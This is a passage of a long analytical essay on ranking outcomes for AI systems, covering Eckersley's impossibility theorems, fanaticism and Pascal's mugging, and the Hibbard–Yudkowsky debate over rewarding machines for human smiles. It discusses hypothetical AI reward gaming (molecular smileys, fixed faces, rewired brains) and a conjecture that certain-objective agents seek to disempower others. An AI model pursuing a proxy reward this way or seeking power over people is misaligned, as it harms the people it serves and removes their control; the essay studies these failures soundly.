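Eckersley was thinking of autonomous weapons, risk scores in criminal justice, and software that helps hospitals allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests. He argues that the theorems apply to any metric such systems might use, including the QALY. He considers four ways of keeping a complete ranking despite the theorems.

The theorems may not matter when the stakes are small. A program that schedules laboratory tests, for example, never has to choose between ten billion people and two thousand billion. Eckersley replies that the same conflicts arise in small decisions, and that a chain of small decisions can have large effects. A human supervisor may not notice, because people often trust such software too readily. But he gives no worked example of a small decision that involves all four conditions, and this theorem would not apply to a scheduler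 that never affects who is born.

A machine could instead learn its values from people. Suppose a supervisor accepts the four conditions and compares the populations two at a time. She judges that Mixed is at least as good as Small, Vast-2 at least as good as Mixed, Vast-3 better than Vast-2, and Small at least as good as Vast-3. A system that gives each population one number has to contradict at least one of her judgements, however many examples it learns from.

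The third suggestion is to find a better trade-off between total and average welfare. Suppose we score a population by its total welfare in billions plus ten times its average. Ten billion people at 100 then get 1,000 points for the total and 1,000 for the average, which looks balanced. But 10,000 billion people at 1 get 10,000 points for the total and 10 for the average, so the average hardly matters and the larger population ranks higher. Eckersley also considers more elaborate schemes, such as a "parliament" in which ethical theories vote. He argues that they have the same problem and that none of them escapes the theorems. He must be right about any scheme that produces a complete and transitive ranking, because the theorems cover all such rankings.

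The remaining option is to accept one of the bad results, as Huemer does. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of them into a machine while experts are so uncertain and there is no political consensus. This is a reason for caution in designing machines, but it doesn't show that Huemer is wrong. One could also reply that a machine that doesn't rank two outcomes may still have to choose between them.

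### How much has to stay uncertain

Eckersley's first alternative is a partial order, which can leave two options unranked. This is different from calling them equally good, as Wang (2025) illustrates in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. A student of Jean-Paul Sartre's had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. If the two options were exactly equal, the prospect of contributing slightly more to the fight would make him prefer to join. But he might still have no preference, which would mean the options were unranked.

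Eckersley proves that a partial order must leave at least two of the conditions uncertain. Suppose it left only the quality condition uncertain, by not ranking Small against Vast-3. The other three conditions would still hold:

$$\text{Small} \le \text{Mixed} \le \text{Vast-2} < \text{Vast-3}$$

By transitivity, Vast-3 is better than Small, so the pair is ranked after all, contrary to the quality condition. The same happens whichever step we leave out, because the other steps still link its two populations. At least two steps must therefore be uncertain.

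Eckersley mentions John Broome's idea of a vague neutral level as an example of an uncertain ranking. To see how this might work on the critical-level view, suppose we don't know where between 0 and 10 the critical level lies, and we call one population better than another only if it scores higher at every level in that range. The scores below are in billions.

| Population | Critical level 0 | Critical level 10 |
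|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | 900 |
| Mixed | 3,000 | −17,000 |
| Vast-2 | 4,000 | −16,000 |
| Vast-3 | 6,000 | −14,000 |

Vast-3 always scores higher than Vast-2, and Vast-2 always scores higher than Mixed, so egalitarian dominance and inequality aversion hold. Small scores lowest at one end of the range and highest at the other, so it is unranked against all three. Only the steps that relied on dominance addition and quality are uncertain.

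This probably doesn't solve the original problem. The quality condition requires Small to be at least as good as Vast-3, but the partial order doesn't rank it that way. Arrhenius (1999) had already proved, in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, that similar conditions conflict even if some populations are unranked. A partial order can avoid ranking populations contrary to such conditions, but it can't satisfy them all.

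Dominance addition is a partial exception. Eckersley words it as the claim that the change does not make the population *worse*, which is compatible with leaving Small and Mixed unranked. Thomas notes that Arrhenius usually uses this wording. Under it, quality is the only condition that is not fully satisfied, although two steps in the cycle are still unranked.

Arrhenius also doubts that anyone has a good reason to leave such gaps. If welfare is all that matters and we can compare the welfare of different people, it's unclear why we couldn't compare excellent lives with barely good ones. Gaps would be easier to explain if liberty mattered too, but we could stipulate that everyone is equally free. The vague critical level suggests one answer, since we may be able to compare lives without knowing how good a life has to be before adding it improves the world.

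Eckersley's second alternative is to give the machine probabilities over complete rankings. It might be 70% sure that one outcome is better than another and 30% sure of the reverse. Suppose the conditions produce a cycle of $n$ steps, and let $P_i$ be the probability that step $i$ is wrong. Every complete ranking breaks at least one step, so

$$P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n \ge 1.$$

If each of these probabilities were below $1/n$, they would add up to less than 1. So at least one step, and the condition behind it, must fail with a probability of at least $1/n$, which is 25% for the four steps here.

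Some conditions may have to be doubted by more than 25%, since hardly anyone would give egalitarian dominance that high a chance of being false. If we are certain of it, at least one of the other three must have at least a one-in-three chance of being false. Longer cycles require less doubt about each step. With ten steps, 10% doubt about each could be enough, which may help explain why every step in a long argument can seem convincing when the conclusion doesn't.

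### Choosing between unranked options

Eckersley thinks the largest difficulty is deciding what a machine should do when its options are unranked. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, search for a clearly better one, or do research to try to break the tie. He admits that none of these is ideal but thinks some will be workable, depending on the application.

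Doing nothing also has consequences: if a program can't rank two patients who need the same donated liver, the liver may be wasted if the program waits too long. The program could ask a person, but that takes time, and the software in a driverless car has to choose a path at every time step. Wang argues that human supervision is insufficient in many such settings. Treating unranked options as equally good would make the ranking inconsistent. If Small were as good as both Vast-2 and Vast-3, those two would have to be equally good, but Vast-3 is better.

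A random choice can also be terrible. Suppose the machine faces the earlier choice between adding thirty people at 5 and adding one person in torment at −100. If the critical level is 0, the thirty people score 150 and the tormented person scores −100. If it is 10, the scores are −150 and −110. Neither option scores higher throughout the range, so they are unranked. This is an improvement on a fixed critical level of 10, under which adding the tormented person would rank higher, but a machine that tossed a coin would still choose the torment half the time.

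Prohibitions might prevent this. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that setting boundaries can work better than optimising when people are uncertain or disagree. Their model is the legal system, in which judges resolve conflicts between rules case by case. A ban on creating lives of torment would remove that option before the machine compared the others. But as a side constraint, it would also forbid creating one such life to prevent five.

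Gaps in the ranking cause another problem when choices are made in sequence. Suppose a planner intends to bring about Vast-3, then switches to Small, which is unranked against Vast-3, and later switches to Vast-2, which is unranked against Small. Neither switch goes against the ranking, but 2,000 billion people will now live at 2 instead of 3.

The policy that helped the woman choosing between Paris and Rome would prevent this, because a planner that had given up Vast-3 could not then accept Vast-2. But the planner has to remember what it rejected, so the policy fails if one agency makes the first switch and another makes the second, with neither knowing about the other's choice.

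Assigning probabilities to rankings creates a similar problem. Suppose a machine considers four rankings equally likely, and each breaks a different step of the cycle. Each step then has a 75% chance of being right. If the machine always prefers whichever of two populations is more likely to be better, it will prefer Mixed to Small, Vast-2 to Mixed, Vast-3 to Vast-2, and Small to Vast-3. A trader could charge it a penny for each exchange. The machine could avoid this by averaging the scores that the four rankings assign, but the averages would form another complete ranking, to which the theorem would apply.

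So neither alternative gives the machine a decision procedure. A partial order can identify cases that need more thought, which is useful if someone is available to think about them.

### Certainty and the power of others

Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always develop the subgoal of disempowering others. He conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless those others are likely to threaten a wide range of objectives.

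This makes some sense, because a machine that treats it as certain that a higher total is always better can raise its expected score by reducing the influence of anyone who might steer the world towards a lower one. It has less reason to interfere if it allows for the possibility that the person is right.

But certainty need not have this effect, since a machine could be certain of an objective that gives great weight to people running their own lives. Uncertainty may not prevent it either, because a partial order still ranks two outcomes when all the rankings behind it agree on them. If controlling more money and computing power would help the machine at every critical level from 0 to 10, it will rank having more above having less. The conjecture about uncertain agents would then depend on whether taking power from others looks good under most objectives, which is the question it was supposed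 to settle.

### One reward or several

Machine learning researchers have a related dispute about whether one number can express everything an agent should pursue. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. David Silver and colleagues argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Their reward is a single number, which they said could represent a weighted combination of objectives.

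Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted sums can't select some reasonable compromises. Suppose a kitchen robot can cook a meal that scores 10 for health and 0 for enjoyment, one that scores 0 and 10, or one that scores 4 on both. If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced meal always scores 4 and the better of the two extreme meals always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights will make the robot cook the balanced meal.

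A designer could solve this particular problem by using the lower of the two scores as the reward, which is still one number. But if any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any gain in speed, and both can vary continuously, no single number can represent the ranking. Such a ranking also violates the continuity axiom.

Single-number *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current situation and the agent's action, also cannot express some rules. Suppose a robot may always pass people on the left or always on the right, but must not mix the two. If both habits earn the highest possible reward, passing on either side must be equally good at each encounter, so mixing them earns just as much. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) gives a proof that a reward made up of several numbers can pick out any set of fixed behaviours, apart from degenerate cases.

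However, an agent that uses several numbers can still rank every option, for example by comparing options on safety and using speed only to break ties. Vamplew and colleagues want agents to track objectives separately so that they can adapt quickly when priorities change, and they think a general AI with a single reward would be more likely to behave unsafely. But their agents still maximise some measure of utility. If that measure ranked every population, Arrhenius's theorems would apply to it.

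Wang argues that current AI agents can't recognise when two options are unranked. Some agents add up weighted objectives, which always produces a complete ranking. Others find the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. But two options on the frontier aren't necessarily hard to compare. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on it, since each offers something the other lacks, even though the choice between them is easy.

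Even if an agent could recognise a hard choice, Wang doubts that it could resolve one as people sometimes do, by deliberating until they form a new preference. The agent would have to change its own objectives, and it's unclear how much freedom people should give it to do that. The same difficulty applies to Eckersley's suggestion that a very capable agent could do research to break a tie. Research might correct the agent's beliefs about the consequences, but Sartre's student could know exactly what would follow from each choice and still be torn.

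Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. They compared the rules on total deaths, regional differences in access and the distance each organ travelled, among other things. They could discard any rule that did worse than another on some measure and no better on the rest, and they left the choice among the others to policymakers. But once policymakers adopt a rule, it ranks all the patients every time a liver becomes available. One of the candidate rules ranks them by a single number, medical urgency minus a penalty for distance.

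## A bet that doubles the world's value or destroys it

Suppose someone has settled on a complete ranking of outcomes after all, and her utility function is the total value of the world. She also has a button. Each press has a 51% chance of doubling all the value there is and a 49% chance of ending the world, which leaves none. If the present world has a value of 1, the expected value of one press is

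$$0.51 \times 2 + 0.49 \times 0 = 1.02.$$

That is more than 1, so she presses. If the world survives, its value is now 2. Pressing again has an expected value of 2.04, so she presses again.

Tyler Cowen put this bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian. He also felt "very strongly" that a Benthamite should be neutral about risks to social welfare, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024). His one caveat was that the two Earths must not interact, because people from the first might have colonised the second anyway. In March 2024, the judge in his fraud case said he was willing to flip a coin over the existence of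 life on earth. But someone can accept the bet without stealing from anyone, so the fraud is weak evidence about whether the reasoning is sound.

| Presses planned | Chance that anything survives | Value if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | about 6 in 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰ | 7.24 |

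It is hard to say which press is the mistake, because each one offers the same odds and the same 2% expected gain on the world as it stands. If the fifth press was right and the sixth is wrong, the reason must be that everything at stake is now worth twice as much, since nothing else has changed.

Planning ahead doesn't help her. Each extra press raises the plan's expected value, so no finite number of presses is best. But if she plans never to stop, she is certain to destroy the world, and the expected value of that plan is zero.

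### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Some people may object to the button only because it gambles with everyone's lives. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a case in which nobody else is at risk. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years, with the probability reduced by another 0.1%, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers your chance of getting it. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket would give you $10^{50{,}000}$ years but has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

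The St Petersburg game leads to a similar result in one step. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes $n$ tosses, she gets $2^n$ units of utility.

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 4 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$$

The sum has no limit, so an expected-utility maximiser would give up any finite amount of utility to play, even though she would get 4 units or less three times out of four. In the original game the prizes were money, and one could answer that a second million matters less than the first, but that answer fails when the prizes are units of utility.

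The game is also better than every one of its possible outcomes, since each of those is finite. Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs drew a sure-loss argument from this in *Infinite Prospects* (2021). In one version, a woman already owns a play of the game, and a genie will tell her how it turns out unless she pays him $50 to go away. Whatever he tells her, she will then pay $100 to swap her finite prize for a fresh play. Before she hears the result, though, her own play is as good as a fresh one, and keeping it saves her the $100. Foreseeing this, she pays the $50 not to hear the result. Sure-loss arguments are the main support for the expected-utility axioms, but this one counts against maximising a utility that has no upper limit.

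*Pascal's Mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a bet in which all the numbers are finite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, coined the name in 2007. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion.

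$$\frac{10^{18}}{10^{16}} - 1 = 99$$

The deal has an expected surplus of 99 happy days, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

Pascal could have lowered his probability as the promise grew. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that he had reasoned this way a moment earlier, when he gave the mugger one chance in a thousand of returning with 100 livres but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. If the probability always falls at least as fast as the prize rises, a bigger promise never makes the offer more attractive. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty of this kind for hypotheses that give one person enormous influence. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could lead people to dismiss such a hypothesis even when it was probable enough to take seriously.

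Pascal could also reason that some other magician might reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet. The two possibilities cancel only if they are exactly equally likely. With $10^{18}$ happy days at stake, a difference of one part in $10^{18}$ between their probabilities is worth one happy day, as much as the wallet, and nobody can estimate the probabilities that precisely.

### When the least certain guesses decide

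The same problem arises without magic. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with $2,000. She can buy bednets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria, or she can fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Funding the research would have a minute chance of allowing blissful lives to continue forever.

Suppose the research would lead to $10^{30}$ lives rather than infinitely many. If the chance of success is one in $10^{25}$, her donation creates 100,000 lives on average. If it is one in $10^{31}$, the average is a tenth of a life. Her choice depends on which figure is closer, but she could not learn that from any experiment or record. Even excellent evidence about bednets may make no difference to the result.

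An incomplete world model therefore does more damage here than in ordinary decisions. A driver whose old map gets a few roads wrong will still complete most of her journeys without trouble. The donor's calculation depends entirely on the part of her model that she knows least about, and a remote hypothesis she never considered might outweigh all the ones she did. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his expected utilities. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint. His argument relies only on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

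### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features.

- **Recklessness.** However good a sure thing is, and however tiny a probability, some finite prize is large enough that the tiny chance of it is better.
- **Timidity.** Sometimes a slight drop in the probability of a prize outweighs any increase in its size, no matter how large.
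- **Non-transitivity.** "Better than" is not transitive among gambles.

The proof has the same structure as the devil's offers. It starts with any sure prize. If timidity is false, we can always lower the probability slightly and raise the prize enough to make the new gamble better. A finite number of such steps can take the probability from 1 down to any level above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure prize, so recklessness follows.

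Someone can refuse the 51% button without being timid, because 49% is not a slight risk. But she would still have to say when to stop pressing a button that has a 99.9% chance of multiplying the world's value by ten. Total utilitarians who maximise expected value never stop pressing either button. Giving up transitivity would block the proof, but then no utility function could represent the ranking, as with populations.

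### A ceiling on utility

Expected-utility maximisers avoid recklessness exactly when utility has an upper limit. Suppose a world worth $v$ times the present one has a utility of

$$u(v) = \frac{1000\,v}{v + 1000}.$$

This is almost equal to $v$ when $v$ is small but never reaches 1,000. The woman at the button presses at 1, 2, 4 and 8, and her next two decisions are closer.

$$\text{At 16:} \quad u(16) = 15.75, \quad 0.51 \times u(32) = 15.81$$

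$$\text{At 32:} \quad u(32) = 31.01, \quad 0.51 \times u(64) = 30.68$$

So she presses at 16 and stops at 32. But reaching 32 takes five successful presses, and 96.5% of the time she destroys the world first.

If her utility has a ceiling of 10, with $u(v) = 10v/(v+10)$, she refuses the first press, because the present world is worth 0.91 and pressing is worth 0.85. But she would accept a 10% chance of a world 1,000 times as good and a 90% chance of nothing, because that is worth 0.99. A lower ceiling would rule out this gamble too, but it would give even less weight to large improvements.

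She also becomes timid once things are going well. With the ceiling of 1,000, a world a million times as good as ours has a utility of just over 999. She would then turn down a 99.9% chance of *any* finite improvement, however large, because its expected utility is below 999. That may be prudent in such a good world, but her choice is harder to defend in one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, where ten billion happy years already brings a person's utility very close to the limit. One coin toss offers ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers $10^{80}$ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. She picks the first toss to avoid the chance of an extra second of misery.

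A ceiling also makes her choices depend on events she cannot affect. An improvement worth one unit adds about 1 to utility if the world's total value is 1, but only about 0.0001 if distant civilisations have already brought the total to 100,000. Ending extreme poverty on Earth would then have trivial value because life had gone well in other galaxies. If she lives in a utopia with a happy recorded history, her help would matter much only if the past was in fact terrible, because only then would the total be far enough below the ceiling. She might therefore prefer helping a few people in the unlikely case that the records are fake to helping everyone in the almost certain case that they are accurate.

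### Ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this rule. If the cut-off were one in a thousand, Pascal would keep his wallet and the donor would buy bednets.

Ignoring small probabilities does much less to stop someone from pressing the button repeatedly. Each press has a 51% chance of success, so someone who considers presses one at a time never faces a probability small enough to ignore. If she considers whole plans, she can choose ten presses, which leave a 0.12% chance of survival, but not eleven, because the 0.06% chance they leave is below her cutoff. If the world survives all ten, she can then plan ten more.

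The rule also depends on how finely she describes the outcomes. Suppose she is offered an even chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off, and if she ignores them all, the offer is worth nothing. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of a gamble, except to break ties. But under their version, a chance just below the cut-off of creating $10^{80}$ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life.

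Smith argues that real people can't calculate probabilities exactly, so any rule must allow a margin of error, including the rule that one may ignore events with a probability of zero. Wilkinson replies that the margin would need its own margin, so if we may ignore events with a probability below some small $\varepsilon$, we may also ignore those below $2\varepsilon$, then $3\varepsilon$, and eventually all events.

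Monton argues that people live only once, so they don't get enough attempts for a long shot to be likely to succeed. Wilkinson answers that in moral matters many people make separate choices, and if they all maximise expected value, the rare successes can make up for the failures. This reply is reasonable for donors who back many different long shots, but it does not work for the button, because one failure destroys everything earlier presses achieved.

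### Accepting the bets

Wilkinson thinks we should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. His own example shows the main drawback. On his view, the donor should fund the positronium research even if its chance of success is one in $10^{100}$, and so almost certainly let someone die for nothing. She should do the same even if the bednets would save a billion people.

He gives little weight to our horror at this, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% risk of a catastrophic loss. These findings are good reasons to distrust quick reactions to small risks, but they don't undermine the objection to the button, where the chance of disaster is almost half.

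One of Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism is that multiplying every value in two gambles by the same amount should not change which is better. The ceiling of 1,000 breaks this rule, since it makes pressing better at 16 but stopping better at 32. Wilkinson grants that it is sensible to take fewer risks as the stakes rise when they are money or apples, but not when they are moral value, because a unit of moral value is by definition worth the same wherever it is added. Views that keep the rule and reject fanaticism have sudden jumps instead, much like the one at Smith and Monton's cut-off.

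Wilkinson's most elaborate argument concerns the Indus Valley civilisation of the Bronze Age. Suppose you prefer a modest sure gain to a tiny chance $\varepsilon$ of a vast one. You are also very uncertain how much value that civilisation contained, though your choice can't affect it. If your uncertainty is spread widely enough, the sure gain barely raises the chance that the world's total value reaches any given level. The long shot raises that chance more, at every level, provided the prize is large enough. Stochastic dominance, a very weak principle, therefore implies that the long shot is better. But if you spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned the exact value, you would choose the sure gain whatever that value was. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

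The argument is less one-sided than it looks, because the woman who pays the genie also knows in advance that any answer will change her mind, and her trouble arises because her utility has no upper limit. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines the Indus Valley argument together with Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies. The version published in 2023 includes a proof that stochastic dominance conflicts with two other principles: that unaffected distant events should never matter to a choice, and that a large enough gain far away can always make up for a loss nearby. Total utilitarians accept the second principle, so they can't fully escape the objection by being reckless.

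Opponents of fanaticism face difficulties too. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that fully satisfying anti-fanatical intuitions requires giving up one of three plausible principles: that "better than" never forms a cycle, that any outcome could be better or worse, and a minimal dominance principle. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) continued the dispute in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, published in a January 2025 issue of *Ethics*, which also published Wilkinson's paper.

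Reckless theories face another problem if infinite payoffs are possible. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize beats any sure thing, so does the same chance of an infinite prize. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but they devote nearly all their resources to seeking a way to achieve infinite value, and they continue as long as they have any doubt that it is impossible.

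Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right may still face this problem. Beckstead and Thomas apply Harsanyi's theorem with moral theories in place of people. If its assumptions hold, a person's utility function is a weighted sum of the utility functions of all the theories she thinks might be true. If one of those theories sets no upper limit on utility, the sum has no upper limit either, so she must be reckless even if she thinks that theory is almost certainly false. She could avoid this by following only the theory she finds most likely, as Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have proposed. But if she were 51% confident in maximising expected total value, she would press the button just as often as someone who was certain of it.

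## A machine rewarded for human smiles

The woman at the button could rely on her number because the example stipulated that it measured the world's value. Someone who builds a machine has no such guarantee and must reward the machine for a proxy it can detect, such as a facial expression. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early proposal of this kind.

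### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001) predicted in *Super-intelligent Machines* that people would build intelligent machines within about a century and much more intelligent ones soon afterwards. He wanted these machines to love people. He doubted that rules such as Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being, could protect people. He argued that rules are always ambiguous, and he imagined a super-intelligent lawyer searching them for loopholes.

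Hibbard proposed instead to choose what the machine is rewarded for. People would first train relatively simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more complex machines as the source of their rewards, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The complex machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and would be rewarded according to these predictions too. The predictions might lead a machine to take a child to the dentist to prevent a toothache next month, which it would never do if its rewards depended only on the child's current expression.

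The same article warns against reducing a machine's values to a single number. A machine that maximised average happiness, for example, might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. If eight people have a happiness of 8 and two have a happiness of 2, the deaths of those two would raise the average from 6.8 to 8.

$$\text{All ten alive: } \frac{8 \times 8 + 2 \times 2}{10} = 6.8$$

$$\text{The unhappy two dead: } \frac{8 \times 8}{8} = 8$$

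Hibbard's model was the love of a mother, who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He did not say how to turn this into a reward, though in 2006 he suggested counting the dead as maximally unhappy and giving unhappiness more weight than happiness. If maximal unhappiness is 0, killing the two lowers the average from 6.8 to 6.4. But the machine could still raise the average by preventing the birth of anyone likely to be less happy than most. And once a programmer specifies how to weigh one child's needs against another's, the machine will usually be maximising a single, more complicated number again.

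### Molecular smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky used Hibbard's plan as an example of failure in a book chapter that he circulated in 2006 and published in 2008. A neural network that learns to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones might also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligent machine that got its rewards from this network would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

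A rough calculation shows why a maximiser might prefer smileys to people. If a smiley takes 10,000 carbon atoms, one gram of carbon is enough for about five billion billion of them, roughly 600 million times as many smiles as eight billion people could produce at once. A machine that counts each smiley as one smile would therefore get very little of its reward from human beings, however happy it made them.

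In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several public mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than people do, and that such a system would not mistake a molecular drawing for a face. He also complained that Yudkowsky had illustrated the danger with a primitive neural network, which Hibbard had never proposed to use.

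In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky retells a story about a neural network trained to detect tanks. Researchers working for the US Army took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They trained the network on half of the photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly. But in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky never found an original source and says the story may not be true.

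Labelled examples do not settle which rule a network learns, even for very small pictures. A picture made of four squares, each black or white, can take sixteen forms. If someone labels ten of these as smiles or non-smiles, there are $2^6 = 64$ ways to label the remaining six, all consistent with the first ten labels. A black-and-white picture 256 squares wide and 256 high can take $2^{65{,}536}$ forms, so nobody could label more than a tiny fraction of them. The rule a network learns therefore depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

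Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smiling person. In his email of 12 June 2006, he argued that even a crude program can do that by checking whether two images are identical. His concern was that the machine might still put them in the same category. If its training examples include human smiles, dogs, cats and boats but no molecular smileys, the examples fit both a rule that counts smileys as smiles and one that doesn't. He added that more computing power would not help, because a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake about the tanks.

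Hibbard replied three days later that people constantly rely on shared categories and mostly understand each other. Almost everyone agrees, for example, about what is human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. This is a good reply about smileys, because we all agree that they are not happy people, but it helps less with cases that nobody has met before. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was bitterly disputed. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off her life support was murder, because no one in ancient Greece had to decide such a case. A machine that could remake the galaxy would create many more cases without precedent.

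By then Hibbard had changed his plan. In a version from 2004, the machine would never stop learning what happiness is, and people's agreement would reinforce its judgements. This would let people correct a mistake about smileys, but only if they noticed it in time. In his first reply, sent on 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky explained why they might not. A young machine can't make molecular smileys, so nobody has a chance to tell it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the smileys far outnumber people's frowns. The machine also has to recognise agreement, and it could make the same kind of mistake there by counting tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as people who agree.

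### Fixed faces and altered people

Suppose the machine's concept of a smile matches ours perfectly. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, perhaps by telling jokes or curing their illnesses. Later it may find surgery more reliable. In Yudkowsky's version, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing". *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) repeats a similar example from Nick Bostrom, in which a machine with the goal "make us smile" paralyses people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. These are still smiles on human faces, but they no longer indicate that anyone is happy.

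Hibbard could fairly answer that he wanted machines to recognise happiness, and that smiles were only one sign of it. If a machine also analysed people's voices and movements, a face paralysed in a smile would be less likely to trigger its reward. A machine that measured happiness directly would get no reward for such a face, but it could still change what makes people happy.

Suppose a woman is struggling to write a novel and rates her satisfaction with life at 6 out of 10. An operation on her brain would make her sincerely rate it at 10 while she sits in an empty room. A machine that maximises satisfaction would perform the operation rather than help her with the novel, which might only raise her rating to 8. Luke Muehlhauser, in an FAQ for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a machine that rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. The psychologist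 Gary Marcus imagined one that puts everybody on a dopamine drip.

| What goes wrong | What the machine does | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Its concept of a smile is too broad | Makes molecular smileys | A more accurate concept of a smile |
| Smiles no longer indicate happiness | Fixes people's faces | A way to measure happiness itself |
| People's happiness no longer depends on how they wanted to live | Alters people's brains | A goal other than maximising measured happiness |

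Hibbard later conceded that the failure in the last row was an error in his plan. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the machine would alter people to make it easier to give them "long-term life satisfaction", his 2008 phrase for its goal. He noted that Marcus Hutter had described the general problem in 2005 and Daniel Dewey in 2011. He still thought Yudkowsky was wrong about the smileys, but called that argument moot.

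The objection is moot against Hibbard's plan, which fails anyway, but the question it raised applies to other plans too. Suppose a designer forbids the machine to alter anyone's brain without consent. She then needs it to recognise consent and to distinguish an alteration from ordinary teaching, medicine and persuasion. If the machine learns these concepts from examples, it may apply them to new cases in ways she would reject.

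### The charge of contradiction

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a smiley from a human face. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, finds this reaction reasonable and extends it to the other stories. If a person proposed to make everyone happy by forcibly rewiring their brains and keeping them in bottles, most of us would question that person's sanity, so it seems odd to call a machine superintelligent when it proposes the same thing.

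The usual answer separates the machine's knowledge from its goal. Its world model may contain every fact about smileys, including that its makers never wanted any. But if the part that assigns rewards still counts smileys as smiles, the machine has a reason to make them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that the machine is its code, not a separate reader who can look the code over and return it if it seems wrong.

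People can understand why they have a desire and still keep it. MIRI noted in a 2017 research agenda that when people learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, they don't suddenly find contraception abhorrent.

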